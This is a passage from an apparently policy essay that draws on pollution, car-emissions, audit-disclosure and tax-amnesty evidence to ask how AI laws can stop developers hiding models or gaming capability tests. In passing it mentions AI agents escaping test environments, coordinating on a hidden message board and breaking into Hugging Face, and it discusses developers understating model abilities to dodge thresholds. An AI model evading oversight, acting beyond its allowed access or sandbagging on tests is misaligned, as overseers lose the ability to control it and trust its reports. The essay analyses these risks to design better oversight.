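Outside the key regions, satellite readings confirmed that the air around the plants had become cleaner. Satellite readings would normally fall by less than chimney readings, because they include sulphur dioxide from other sources. Among the most isolated plants, the two falls were almost identical, at about 27 log points. In the key regions, satellite readings showed no fall, even though plants there reported the largest cuts.

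Karplus and colleagues looked for innocent explanations. Other factories nearby might have polluted more and masked a real improvement, but their monitors showed no significant change, though those readings could also have been wrong. Leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, made no difference. Plants in the key regions also tended to report much better compliance after gaps in their data, which averaged 19 days. Some managers may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. Others may have moved production to dirtier units without monitors, which would not have required false readings.

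The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Only about a fifth of the observations from the isolated plants came from key regions, and the satellite figure for that group has a margin of error of roughly 20 log points in either direction. Those plants may therefore have made real cuts about as large as those elsewhere. The study provides stronger evidence that they exaggerated their improvement than that they made none.

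Many plants in the key regions openly reported breaking the new limit. When it took effect, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100% to about half. Nearly half of the plants had still not complied in June 2016. Those that failed tended to have smaller, older boilers, for which better pollution controls may have been difficult or expensive.

Karplus and colleagues note that the penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. A manager at one of these plants who couldn't meet the new limit therefore had little reason to report honestly. Legislators can correct that without loosening the limit. An AI law could punish a false report about a model's abilities much more heavily than an honest report that the model had crossed a threshold.

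### European cars

European carmakers used to get an official carbon dioxide rating for each model from a laboratory test. In 2007 the European Union announced that each firm's new cars would have to average 130 grams per kilometre, adjusted for weight. The rule began to apply in 2012 and took full effect in 2015. A firm whose cars stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 for every car it sold, when the average car cost €22,250.

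Every firm met the European Union's emissions target for new cars by 2014. Reynaert (2020), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, studied how they did it using sales data from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions fell by 14% after the target was announced. Fuel-saving technology seemed to be improving twice as fast as before, and firms had not cut emissions by changing their prices or selling smaller cars. But when Reynaert used estimates of on-road fuel use, only 30% of the extra improvement showed up. The other 70% came from gaming the test, which means lowering a car's emissions in the laboratory but not in ordinary driving.

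The EU wanted its standard to cut car emissions by 18%, but in Reynaert's model of the car market it cut actual emissions by only 5%. Reynaert elsewhere estimates that the cut would have been 12.6% if firms had met the standard with real technology alone. Buyers and carmakers would then have paid more, because real technology costs more than preparing for a test.

Other policies may explain part of the fall in official ratings. Many EU countries began changing their car taxes after 2007, and Reynaert built the model partly to separate the effect of the standard from changes like these. Some of the widening in the gap between test and road emissions could also have come before the standard. *Ending the cheating and collusion*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, puts the gap at 9% in 2000 and 42% in 2017. Over that period, emissions fell by 31% in the test and 10% on the road.

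Even so, this is the clearest of the three cases in which a strict rule left officials worse informed. Their test had measured emissions fairly accurately, but it became much less accurate once large penalties depended on the result. The visible share would not have reflected this loss, because officials still knew about every model on sale even though they knew less about its emissions.

Some of the gaming was probably lawful, since an undemanding test leaves plenty of room to prepare a car for it, but Volkswagen's conduct was not. In September 2015, US regulators announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and switched the pollution controls fully on only during the test. The case concerned nitrogen oxides rather than carbon dioxide. It came to light because outside researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road.

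Customers may have little reason to expose this kind of gaming. *Corrective Policy and Goodhart's Law* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2016) shows in theory that buyers can benefit from it, even when it misleads them, because it keeps prices lower. An AI developer's customers might likewise have little reason to expose the developer for keeping a model on the market by understating what it could do.

Tests of AI models could lose their value in the same way. Most test results currently have few consequences, so developers have little reason to distort them. If a law blocked the release of any model that scored too high on a test of hacking ability, developers would have a much stronger reason to do so. Officials would then need a check that developers couldn't prepare for, much as the car regulators needed measurements from the road.

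### Inspections and fines

Studies of enforcement under an unchanged limit are more encouraging. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed the evidence and found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations both at the plants that received them and at other plants. They also found significant reductions in emissions, which is important for the question of hiding because a plant could lower its recorded violations just by keeping worse records.

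The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Enforcement to Reduce Pollution* quotes Gray's view that firms the government has already targeted are substantially less likely to offend again, with steel mills as one example. A fine also affects other plants, probably because it makes the regulator more credible. AI has so few leading firms that every developer would hear about the first large fine within hours.

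*Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a later survey by Shimshack, draws on evidence from tax and workplace safety as well as pollution. It also concludes that traditional enforcement has important deterrent effects, but deterrence has limits and can't fully explain how firms behave.

Like the OSHA injury studies, much of this research is weakened by its reliance on data that firms report themselves. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, plants measure and report their own discharges, so a fine might lead a plant to report less pollution instead of causing less. The Gujarat audits are stronger evidence because the readings became more accurate and the factories also polluted less.

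Most of the studies in Gray and Shimshack's review come from North America, so Almer and Goeschl tested the idea in Germany. They followed 44 counties in the state of Baden-Württemberg from 1995 to 2005 and found that illegal waste disposal fell when offenders were more likely to face criminal sanctions. Prosecutors' decisions to take cases to trial also reduced it. German law protects suspects' privacy, so the public, including potential offenders, often first learns of a prosecution when it reaches open court. The effects were substantially larger when added up over five years.

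AI developers' incident reports are largely confidential. If a regulator also settled its cases quietly, it would lose much of the benefit of punishing violators.

Almer and Goeschl found that the number of reported offences varied with how much a county depended on industry for jobs or tax income. They see this as a sign that local interests affect how hard officials look for offences and how often people report them. A government that depends heavily on a few AI companies for tax revenue or growth could face similar pressure.

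There is less evidence on the severity of penalties. Ichinose and Yamamoto studied illegal dumping of industrial waste in Japan's 47 prefectures from 1997 to 2006, when the government repeatedly raised the penalties. The maximum prison sentence had reached five years by the time they wrote. They found fewer incidents when sentences were longer, and about half as many cases were reported in 2006 as in 2001. But the maximum sentence was the same nationwide at any given time, so the estimate relies on comparing different years. Other nationwide changes in those years could be partly responsible for the decline.

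Another problem with the German and Japanese studies is that both count only reported incidents. Reports would fall whether heavier penalties made dumpers stop or made them hide their waste more carefully. Malik's reasoning, that larger fines encourage offenders to spend more on avoiding detection, could therefore be right about some dumpers without these studies detecting it. The studies support the claim that enforcement deters, but they are weak evidence against the claim that severe penalties make the remaining offenders hide more carefully.

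### Why the results differ

The Chinese study comes closest to isolating the effect of how much a limit is tightened. It compares two groups of plants that had the same kind of monitors and the same deadline, but one group's limit was four times as strict as the other's. Plants with the looser limit made real cuts, and their rate of compliance was close to 100% by early 2015. Plants with the stricter limit reported improvements that satellite data couldn't confirm. The comparison isn't perfect, since the stricter limit applied in heavily polluted regions, where managers may also have been under more political pressure to show results.

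Gujarat is the opposite case, because only the auditing changed there. The factories' response suggests that many could have afforded to comply all along but had no need to.

The cost of complying also matters when the rule stays the same. In Japan, prefectures with more plants for incinerating or reducing waste had less illegal dumping, presumably because lawful disposal was easier and cheaper there. Prefectures with more landfill sites had more dumping, however, so adding just any kind of capacity isn't enough. Sigman's estimates for the value of used oil also suggest that the cost of complying matters.

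Giving firms more time to comply helps only if someone checks their actual performance. Karplus and colleagues suggest giving plants longer to meet tough standards while making it clear that enforcement will be strong. The European carmakers had eight years between the announcement of the standard and its full application, and used part of that time to get better at the test.

Current AI laws require little of firms. A quarterly summary of internal risks costs a large developer very little, so a firm that omits something probably has a reason other than expense, such as embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. California's weak point is measurement, as Gujarat's was before the experiment, and the evidence suggests that better checking would do more good than a higher fine.

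A ban is the largest step a legislator can take, and the earlier calculation showed how much larger a penalty it needs. The pollution studies give some support to the view that firms will hide models under a ban, especially if officials have no independent way to find them. They give much less support to the claim that any demanding rule backfires, since plants in most of China showed no apparent deception when their limit was halved. But legislators can't always choose a smaller step, because if a model is dangerous enough, tightening a limit gradually would leave people exposed in the meantime.

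### Bans on using AI

Italy blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Many users got around the block, as Kreitmeir and Raschky found, but OpenAI complied. It withdrew the service from Italy, negotiated with the data protection authority, and restored access about four weeks later after making changes.

Employees whose companies forbid AI tools are in much the same position as the Italian programmers. They can paste a document into a chatbot on a personal phone in a few seconds, leaving no record on the employer's network. The employer may then know less about where its confidential information goes than if it had approved one tool and kept logs. On this small scale, the argument that strict rules lead to concealment is quite plausible.

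It is hard to test with surveys whether stricter rules increase concealment. Employees who admit to hiding AI use may have done so because they feared a ban, wanted credit for the work, or worried about being given more of it. Showing that a ban caused the hiding would require comparing similar workplaces with and without one, preferably using records from the AI tools as well as what employees report.

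Even good evidence about employees who hide their AI use would be little help in predicting whether frontier developers would hide models. An employee acts alone, needs no special equipment and risks a job at worst. To hide a frontier model, a developer needs thousands of chips, a team that can keep quiet for months and a way to explain the spending to investors. A few inspectors could also visit every leading developer each month, whereas no employer or government could watch all the millions of people who use AI at work.

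Carmakers are a closer match. They are few and large, and regulators, investors and journalists follow them closely. Even so, they gamed the emissions test for years, and Volkswagen cheated outright. But they hid how their cars performed, not the cars themselves, because they had to show the cars to buyers to sell them. An AI developer that wants to sell a model is in the same position, so if it hides anything, it will probably hide what the model can do. Outsiders can test a car on public roads, but they have no similar way to test a model that a firm keeps for its own research.

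## Whether firms report their own violations

When outsiders can't examine a model, officials may still learn about it from the developer, if the developer has enough reason to tell them. In Kaplow and Shavell's theory, a firm reports its own breach when the penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered lower penalties to polluters that report their own violations, and several researchers have studied which firms accept the offer and how they behave afterwards.

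The offer followed complaints that firms were worse off for being honest. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes how the brewer Coors learned from a costly audit of its Colorado operations that spilled beer was causing illegal ethanol emissions. State officials would never have known without the audit, but they used what Coors disclosed to seek more than $1 million in fines. A firm that hears of such a case may decide not to look for its own violations.

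By August 2001, 26 states had passed laws that kept firms' internal audits out of court, gave firms immunity for violations they reported and corrected, or did both. Research on these laws suggests that keeping audits confidential tended to reduce pollution, while sweeping immunity tended to increase it because firms had less reason to prevent violations. EPA considered the broader state laws excessive and made firms a narrower offer, known as the Audit Policy.

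### What the Audit Policy offers

Environmental fines in the United States generally have two parts. One depends on how serious the violation was, and the other recovers what the firm gained by breaking the rule. EPA now waives all of the first part if a firm meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the firm meets every condition except having found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme. The agency can still collect the second part. It also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that discloses a crime in good faith and meets the other conditions. The main ones are:

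- The firm must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it. The clock starts when any officer, employee or agent has reasonable grounds to believe that a violation has occurred or may have occurred.
- The firm must come forward before a regulator would probably have found the violation anyway.
- The firm must have found the violation voluntarily, and not through monitoring that the law already required.
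- The firm must correct the violation, usually within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another.
- The same facility must not have had the same or a closely related violation in the past three years, and the violation must not belong to a pattern across the firm's facilities over the past five.
- The violation must not have caused serious actual harm, posed an imminent and substantial danger, or broken the terms of an order or settlement.

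Recovering what a firm gained from a violation discourages it from abusing an offer of leniency. Pfaff and colleagues imagine a factory that expects an inspection every December. If it could keep the savings from breaking the rules, it might turn off its smokestack scrubber every January, claim in November to have just discovered the problem, and ask for leniency.

### Why most disclosures concern paperwork

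By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA cited these figures as evidence of success. Pfaff and colleagues compared the disclosed violations with those EPA had found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but 17% of those EPA had found. The average fine, before any reduction, was $5,674 for a disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in cases EPA handled through its own administrative courts and more than $500,000 in those it took to federal court.

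One company could greatly affect the totals. A 1998 EPA newsletter described 600 violations, and 511 of them appear to have been failures by the telephone company GTE to tell state agencies and fire departments about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

The way EPA calculates the discount may be part of the explanation. Suppose the total fine is *F*, a share *x* of it reflects the seriousness of the violation, and the probability of detection is *p*. A firm that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), because the agency still recovers the firm's gain from the violation. A firm that stays silent pays *pF* on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper when *x* is greater than 1 − *p*, regardless of the size of the fine.

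GTE's potential fine consisted of the $52,264 it had gained from its violations, about 2% of the total, and another $2.38 million. It was better off reporting if it thought its chance of getting caught was above roughly 2%. If a factory's savings on pollution controls made up half of its potential fine, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of getting caught was above 50%. Pfaff and colleagues had figures for seven other disclosed cases. In five of them, the gain was 2% or less of the total fine. This fits the explanation, but seven cases are too few to confirm it.

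The formula also leaves out the cost of fixing the problem. GTE had to file some notices, whereas a factory might have to install new equipment. This difference gives firms another reason to disclose paperwork violations but not emissions violations.

The pattern might also arise because the law already requires many plants to monitor their emissions, and violations found that way don't qualify for the discount. Pfaff and colleagues doubt this explanation, since EPA kept finding emissions violations that the required monitoring had evidently missed. They also speculate that some firms report trivial violations as "red herrings" to distract officials from worse ones. If so, the policy could do harm, because officials have to process every report and have less time to look for serious pollution.

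Paperwork violations can matter, since firefighters need to know which buildings contain acid. They could be the most important violations in AI, because the current laws consist largely of duties to report. A developer that left a powerful model out of its quarterly summary would have committed a paperwork violation. But correcting the omission might have worse consequences for the developer than it did for GTE, if officials responded by restricting the model.

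### Whether fear of detection leads firms to disclose

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them, prosecuted them, or targeted them for extra scrutiny through a programme that encouraged disclosure. Toffel and Short conclude from this and related work that firms usually come forward when they are afraid of getting caught (*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?*, 2007).

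A 2006 study found no such effect. It compared 551 companies that had used the Audit Policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that EPA had caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Inspections and enforcement actions were not associated with companies being more likely to disclose violations. Large companies were more likely to disclose than small ones.

The choice of comparison group may account for this result. EPA had caught every company in that group, presumably often through an inspection, so these companies had probably received more official attention than most. Even if inspections encourage disclosure, disclosers might not have received more attention than this group. Stretesky and Gabriel (2005), whose work Toffel and Short describe, also compared disclosers with companies that regulators had caught, but looked at how often inspectors visited each industry and region.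 They found more disclosure where inspections were common. A firm may therefore respond to what happens to its neighbours and competitors even if no inspector has visited it.

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) compared facilities that disclosed violations with all of the roughly 631,000 facilities that EPA regulated for hazardous waste. Facilities that were inspected more often were more likely to disclose. But this may be because inspectors visit most often where there are the most violations, and those facilities have more to disclose. The 2006 study avoids this problem because every company in it had broken a rule. Together, the studies make it likely that fear of detection encourages disclosure, though none of them assigned inspections at random.

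Disclosure was also rare in Stafford's data, with only 325 of the facilities disclosing a violation in 2001. Inspectors visited about 3% of the facilities that year and found violations at roughly a third of those. The rate at the other facilities was probably lower, because inspectors choose where to look. But even if only one facility in 30 had a violation, about 21,000 could have disclosed one, and fewer than 2% of them did. Nearly 90% of the facilities had gone five years without an inspection, so most violators had little reason to expect to be caught.

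The hazardous-waste figures suggest that offering leniency would bring in very few reports unless officials inspected AI developers much more often than that.

### How firms and regulators behave after a disclosure

Officials would gain more from a disclosure if it also showed that the firm was checking its own work properly. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, tested this with 19,986 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, 688 of which had disclosed a violation. They matched each discloser with facilities in the same industry that had the same recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement, and counted abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

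After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases than the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year in a sample that had averaged 1.7 a year beforehand. Inspections of the disclosers fell by 17%. But both reductions came from facilities with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before, where releases and inspections each fell by 23%. Facilities with worse records showed no significant change in either.

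The disclosers and the matched facilities had followed similar trends before the disclosures, which makes it less likely that the disclosers were already improving faster. Facilities report their own abnormal releases, however, which weakens the evidence. In the article's published version, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators had shifted their attention away from disclosers, and concluded from the disclosers' later performance that they deserved less scrutiny.

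Stafford also found that disclosers faced a lower chance of inspection, but in the hazardous-waste data the benefit was larger for facilities with poor records. Stafford's model builds on Harrington's two groups, in which officials inspect firms with bad records more often. Disclosure can help a firm leave the bad group, while a firm in the good group has little to gain. Toffel and Short suggest instead that officials interpret an ambiguous signal in line with what they already believe about a firm. Neither result can simply replace the other, because the studies cover different programmes and Stafford followed facilities for only a year after disclosure, while Toffel and Short followed them for up to five.

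If Stafford's result holds more widely, firms can benefit from reporting some violations while hiding others. In the model, a firm can pollute deliberately while disclosing its accidental spills. When regulators make disclosure more rewarding, more firms disclose, but fewer may control their pollution, because disclosure has become an easier way to avoid inspections. An AI developer could likewise report many small incidents while hiding its most capable model. Officials could guard against this by continuing to inspect firms that report a lot.

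Firms often fear that a disclosure will make officials suspicious. Their fear has some basis. A former EPA lawyer told Toffel and Short that the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag", and one inspector said a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. Another inspector said a disclosure would make her less suspicious. The fear seems exaggerated, since neither study found that disclosers faced more inspections afterwards.

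It is also unclear how much internal audits improve compliance in the long run. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012), in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, describe two studies with different results. One found better compliance with air-pollution rules at plants whose parent companies had audit programmes. The other found no significant effect on long-term compliance among hazardous-waste producers in Michigan. Evans and her co-authors show that the estimated benefit can depend on whether researchers account for how a company divides decisions between its headquarters and its plants.

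EPA now processes routine disclosures automatically through an online system. In 2022, the agency's Inspector General criticised weak screening of disclosures. The trade publication EHS Daily Advisor mentions one case in which a release forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another in which an employee died. Serious harm is supposed to rule out leniency, so an automatic system must reliably send cases like these to a person. This would be less of a problem with AI for California or the European Commission, because they deal with few enough developers for staff to read every report.

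### What an AI developer risks by reporting

A firm that uses the Audit Policy admits to breaking the law, but a developer that reports a critical safety incident to California on time is doing what SB 53 requires. The developer may owe no penalty under that law unless the incident shows that it broke its own published safety framework. Lawsuits under other laws are a greater risk to it.

SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but it doesn't stop the state from using them in court, and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other agencies. The law also has no fixed penalty reduction for a developer that admits to a late or missing report, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

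The public can't yet tell how many reports the law has produced. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its anonymised annual summaries until 2027, and reports to the European Commission are largely confidential too. The best-known European report, OpenAI's on the break-in at Hugging Face, concerned an attack the victim had already made public, so it doesn't do much to show whether developers report incidents nobody else has noticed. When officials publish figures, they should compare the incidents firms report with those that outsiders or inspectors find, as Pfaff and colleagues did for pollution, because a long list of minor reports would be weak evidence of openness.

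Reducing SB 53's fines for developers that report themselves would do little to encourage reporting. If a developer that had missed a deadline expected a 10% chance of discovery, a full waiver would be worth at most $100,000, and a single lawsuit could cost many times as much. Under the EU's AI Act, where a large developer's fine could reach €300 million, a full waiver would be worth up to €30 million at the same chance of discovery. Leniency is therefore a stronger incentive in a strict law than in a mild one, provided officials have a reasonable chance of discovering the violation.

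For most fines under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, national authorities are to consider whether the company reported its own infringement. The separate provision on fines for general-purpose models doesn't list self-reporting as a factor, though it requires the Commission to set proportionate fines.

By contrast, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026 and prohibits certain harmful uses of AI, protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through testing. The company doesn't have to tell the state what it found. This resembles a proposal by Pfaff and Sanchirico, who argue that regulators can encourage firms to investigate themselves without requiring disclosure. Regulators would lower the fine just enough to offset the extra risk of detection that an internal investigation creates. For example, if an audit raised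 the risk of detection from 10% to 40%, a $1 million fine would fall to $250,000, keeping the expected penalty at $100,000.

This would remove a developer's incentive to avoid monitoring its own tests. But officials would learn less than under a policy that requires disclosure, which is a serious drawback when their main problem is that they can't see what developers are doing.

Legislators could also limit how a company's report can be used against it. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 bars courts from admitting a company's incident report as evidence, and generally bars regulators from basing enforcement on information they obtained only through such a report. Courts can still admit other evidence, such as the company's server logs. A similar rule for AI would let a developer describe an incident frankly without creating evidence against itself, and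 people harmed by the incident could still sue. The developer might still worry that officials would learn from its report which logs to ask for.

### Whether the Audit Policy's terms would suit AI

Some of EPA's conditions would work well for AI developers. The 21-day reporting period starts when any employee has reasonable grounds for concern, so a firm can't delay it by keeping its leaders uninformed. An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May 2026. Under a similar rule, the company would have had until about mid-June to report it and qualify for leniency, weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. EPA also accepts disclosures of violations that "may" have occurred. Under a similar rule, a developer that was unsure whether a reporting duty covered an incident could report it without conceding that it did.

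Other conditions would exclude many of the reports that officials most want. A developer that runs similar tests every week is likely to see similar failures, so it would soon count as a repeat violator. California alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times. After the first few incidents, the company might have had nothing to gain from an offer like EPA's. An exclusion for serious harm would remove the discount in the worst cases. And if a law required developers to monitor their models, violations found through that monitoring wouldn't qualify.

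Legislators could keep the full penalty for the harm but reduce the penalty for late reporting. They could also count an incident as a repeat only if the developer had failed to fix the cause of an earlier one. A developer would then have a reason to keep reporting new failures, but would gain nothing from repeatedly reporting a problem it had decided to ignore.

### Voluntary disclosure by chip sellers

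Under guidelines that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security revised in September 2024, a company that voluntarily discloses an export-control violation generally starts from half the penalty it would otherwise face. Officials treat a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor.

Penalizing firms for staying silent could be useful in AI law as well. In Stafford's model, making disclosure cheaper can weaken a firm's reasons to comply. Raising the penalty for silence also makes reporting more attractive relative to hiding, but it doesn't reward the original violation. However, it gives a firm that has already decided to stay silent another reason to hide the evidence, which is the danger Sanchirico sees in punishing concealment.

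If a chip seller reports that a customer has passed advanced chips to a forbidden buyer, the report may lead officials to the buyer and to others in the chain. The seller may have done nothing worse than fail to check the customer carefully, and it loses future sales to that customer but not its whole business. A smuggler would lose much more and could face prison, so the same reduction in penalty is unlikely to persuade one to come forward.

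### Errors and deliberate breaches

In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched the Aviation Safety Reporting Program, which protects people who report mistakes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives the penalty for a violation if the person reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver covers only inadvertent violations and excludes crimes and accidents.

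This arrangement suits errors because a pilot who strays from the assigned altitude gains nothing from the mistake. Once the threat of punishment is gone, the pilot has little to lose by reporting it, and other pilots may learn from it. Someone who breaks a rule deliberately usually benefits from it, and may have to give up that benefit after confessing. Waiving the penalty for deliberate breaches could also encourage more of them, as in the example of the factory that switches off its scrubber every January.

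The aviation programme's reputation is stronger than the formal evidence for it. Toffel and Short cite congressional auditors, who found in 2004 that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate its overall effectiveness.

Under a similar system for AI, engineers could report directly to a neutral body when agents escape their test environments, monitoring tools fail, or staff overlook warnings. Such a report might have brought OpenAI's message board to wider attention. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, where many thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. A report about hundreds of agents sharing a message board would probably identify the company and perhaps the team. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, employees at any lab might want a legal guarantee against retaliation as well as a promise of confidentiality.

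Neither this kind of system nor a standing offer like EPA's is likely to get a developer to report a valuable model it has hidden on purpose, because waiving the fine doesn't make up for losing the model. The developer might report the model if it thought officials were about to find it, but by then it would be too late to qualify under EPA's terms.

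## Whether an amnesty brings hidden activity into view

A government that is about to get better at finding hidden models could offer their developers a last chance to disclose them for a lighter penalty. Tax authorities have made offers like this for decades, often to people with undeclared money abroad. A tax amnesty lets people declare hidden income or assets before a deadline. They usually pay at least part of the tax they owe, sometimes with a reduced fine, and the government agrees not to prosecute them.

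A tax amnesty can reveal hidden assets quickly, and officials can tax them from then on. But people who have seen one amnesty may expect another and hide money until it comes. Those who paid on time may doubt that it was worthwhile.

Tax amnesties have a poor record overall. Le Borgne and Baer (2008), in *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, concluded that successful amnesties are the exception and that the costs often exceed the benefits. The best ones relied on improving the tax authority's ability to enforce the law. Even an amnesty with a good reputation may change little in the long run. Islam, in *Tax Amnesty and Tax Revenue*, tested Ireland's quarterly tax revenue between 1957 and 2001 for a change of trend and found one in 1996, eight years after the country's supposedly successful amnesty of 1988. The test showed no sign of a lasting improvement from the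 amnesty, though it could easily miss a gain that was small relative to Ireland's total tax revenue.

People's expectations about future amnesties may explain some of the disappointing results. According to *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, compliance can rise if people expect tougher enforcement with any future amnesty, and fall if they expect another amnesty with lax enforcement.

### How an easy way back can encourage hiding

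Many countries let tax evaders come forward at any time for a reduced fine. *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes* (Langenmayr, 2015) models how such an offer affects whether people evade tax at all. In the model, people hide their money before they know how likely they are to be caught, and can decide whether to confess once they find out. Without such new information, someone who had weighed the risks and chosen to hide money would have no reason to confess later. Germany gave evaders new information of this kind from 2010, when it began buying customer data on a large scale from former employees of banks in tax havens.

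Suppose that a person owes $100 in tax and would pay $300, including the fine, if the tax office found out. The chance of detection is normally 5%, but there is a 20% chance of a leak from the person's bank, which would raise it to 60%. The expected payments are:

| | No leak | Leak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares from the start | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Hides, with no way back | $15 | $180 | $48 |
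| Hides, but can confess after a leak and pay only the tax | $15 | $100 | $32 |

The amnesty lowers the cost of hiding money by $16 on average. Langenmayr assumes that evasion also troubles people's consciences, some more than others. Someone who found this as unpleasant as losing $60 would declare the money without the amnesty, because hiding it would cost the equivalent of $108. With the amnesty, hiding it would cost at most $92, so they would hide it.

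A government can remove the extra temptation to hide by charging more for a confession. If confessing after a leak cost $180, hiding would again cost $48 on average, and the person would be no worse off confessing than staying silent. But any price low enough to make confession clearly attractive would also make hiding slightly more attractive beforehand.

In Langenmayr's model, governments should accept this drawback only if confessions save them work. A survey of German tax offices suggested that they do. Assessing the tax cost an estimated €2,620 on average after a confession, compared with €22,400 when officials had to piece the case together themselves. The survey received only 18 answers, which varied widely. An AI regulator might save even more, because without the developer's help it would be very hard to reconstruct what a secret model had done.

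Langenmayr tested the prediction about evasion on an American programme from 2009, using US residents' deposits in a group of offshore banking centres. She compared them with deposits from a weighted mix of other countries, mostly Canada, which had followed a similar path before the programme. Both fell afterwards, but American deposits fell less, which Langenmayr interprets as a sign that the programme increased evasion.

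This evidence is weaker than the theory. The figures included deposits that people had declared and deposits belonging to companies. The group of banking centres excluded Switzerland, which held 42% of the accounts declared in the 2009 programme. The US government was putting heavy pressure on Swiss banks at the time. If some Americans responded by moving their money from Zurich to Singapore or the Cayman Islands, the move would look like new evasion in these data.

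### Quiet disclosure in the United States

The American programme was part of a wider crackdown. In July 2008 a federal judge allowed the tax authorities to demand information about the American customers of UBS, a Swiss bank, without knowing who those customers were. The government wanted details of 52,000 customers and eventually obtained 4,450 names. Nobody explained publicly how the bank and the American and Swiss governments chose the names, so the other customers could not be sure they were safe.

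The IRS opened its disclosure programme in March 2009 and closed it in October. Participants had to pay six years of unpaid tax with interest, plus penalties of 20% of that tax and 20% of the value of the hidden assets. In return they escaped prosecution. Outside the programme, someone who had deliberately failed to report an account could owe the greater of $100,000 or half its balance for each violation. People already under investigation could not join.

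*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) used confidential tax records to study the effects. Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts must report them every year. About 40,000 US residents a year had been reporting for the first time, but in 2009 about 90,000 did. The researchers attribute the extra 50,000 people, whose accounts were worth about $100 billion, to the crackdown as a whole.

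Only about 15,000 people joined the programme. The other 35,000 or so began reporting their accounts as if they had recently opened them. Most did not correct their reports for earlier years, so they avoided back taxes and penalties but risked prosecution if the IRS looked into those years.

The pattern of new filings suggests that many of these "quiet" disclosers had been hiding accounts, and were not just honest people who had only recently heard of the reporting rule. The number of new filers with accounts in tax havens tripled, a much larger increase than for accounts elsewhere, and there was little change among Americans living abroad. First-time filers outside the programme also began to declare much more investment income. Johannesen and colleagues estimate that the crackdown raised an extra $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion in tax a year, most of it from quiet disclosers.

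People seem to have joined the programme when they thought the IRS was likely to catch them. About 45% of participants disclosed a Swiss account, compared with fewer than 10% of quiet disclosers. Accounts in the Cayman Islands, which the crackdown had not targeted, were common among quiet disclosers but almost absent from the programme. The $100 billion was only about a tenth of American households' estimated offshore wealth.

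An AI developer could also disclose quietly, by listing a model it had hidden for a year in its next summary of internal risks as if the model were new. Officials would learn that the model existed, which is most of what they need to oversee it from then on, but not what it had done during that year or whether it had helped to build other models. Asking developers when they first used each model would make quiet disclosure harder, because a developer would have to lie or admit that it had hidden the model.

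### Whether people who come forward stay honest

An amnesty achieves little if people declare their assets once and then find a lawful way to escape the tax. Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues (2022), in *Tax evasion and tax avoidance*, examined this in Norway, where about 1,500 mostly wealthy people disclosed hidden foreign assets between 2008 and 2016. They owed up to ten years of back taxes but no penalty. The researchers call Norway's scheme an amnesty, although it is a standing offer with no closing date.

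After they came forward, the disclosers' tax payments rose by about 30% relative to those of taxpayers with similar wealth, income and age, and the increase lasted for all four years the researchers followed them. The researchers found almost no increase in lawful avoidance, such as moving abroad, holding assets through a company or buying lightly taxed property. The one exception was a small rise in new holding companies before people disclosed. They could not observe every kind of avoidance, but any increase they missed was too small to cancel out the extra tax.

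This is encouraging, but avoidance may be easier for an AI developer than for a wealthy Norwegian, who has to rearrange investments or leave the country. If a rule covers only "extensive" internal use, a developer might only need to describe its work differently.

Norway also shows how much the threat of detection matters. Before 2008, officials had almost no means of finding money abroad, and few people used the scheme. One wave of disclosures began when Norway signed information treaties with tax havens, and another followed an agreement in November 2013 to exchange bank information automatically. Automatic exchange seems to have had a similar effect in Switzerland. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) found that people's reported wealth rose by 50% on average when they entered the Swiss amnesty, and stayed at the higher level.

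### Argentina's three amnesties

Argentina held three amnesties within seven years. The first two, in 2009 and 2013–15, each revealed assets worth roughly 1% of GDP. *Revealing 21% of GDP in Hidden Assets* (Londoño-Vélez and Tortarolo, 2025) reports that the third, in 2016, revealed assets worth US$117 billion, or 21% of GDP, from about 255,000 people and firms. Four fifths of these assets were abroad.

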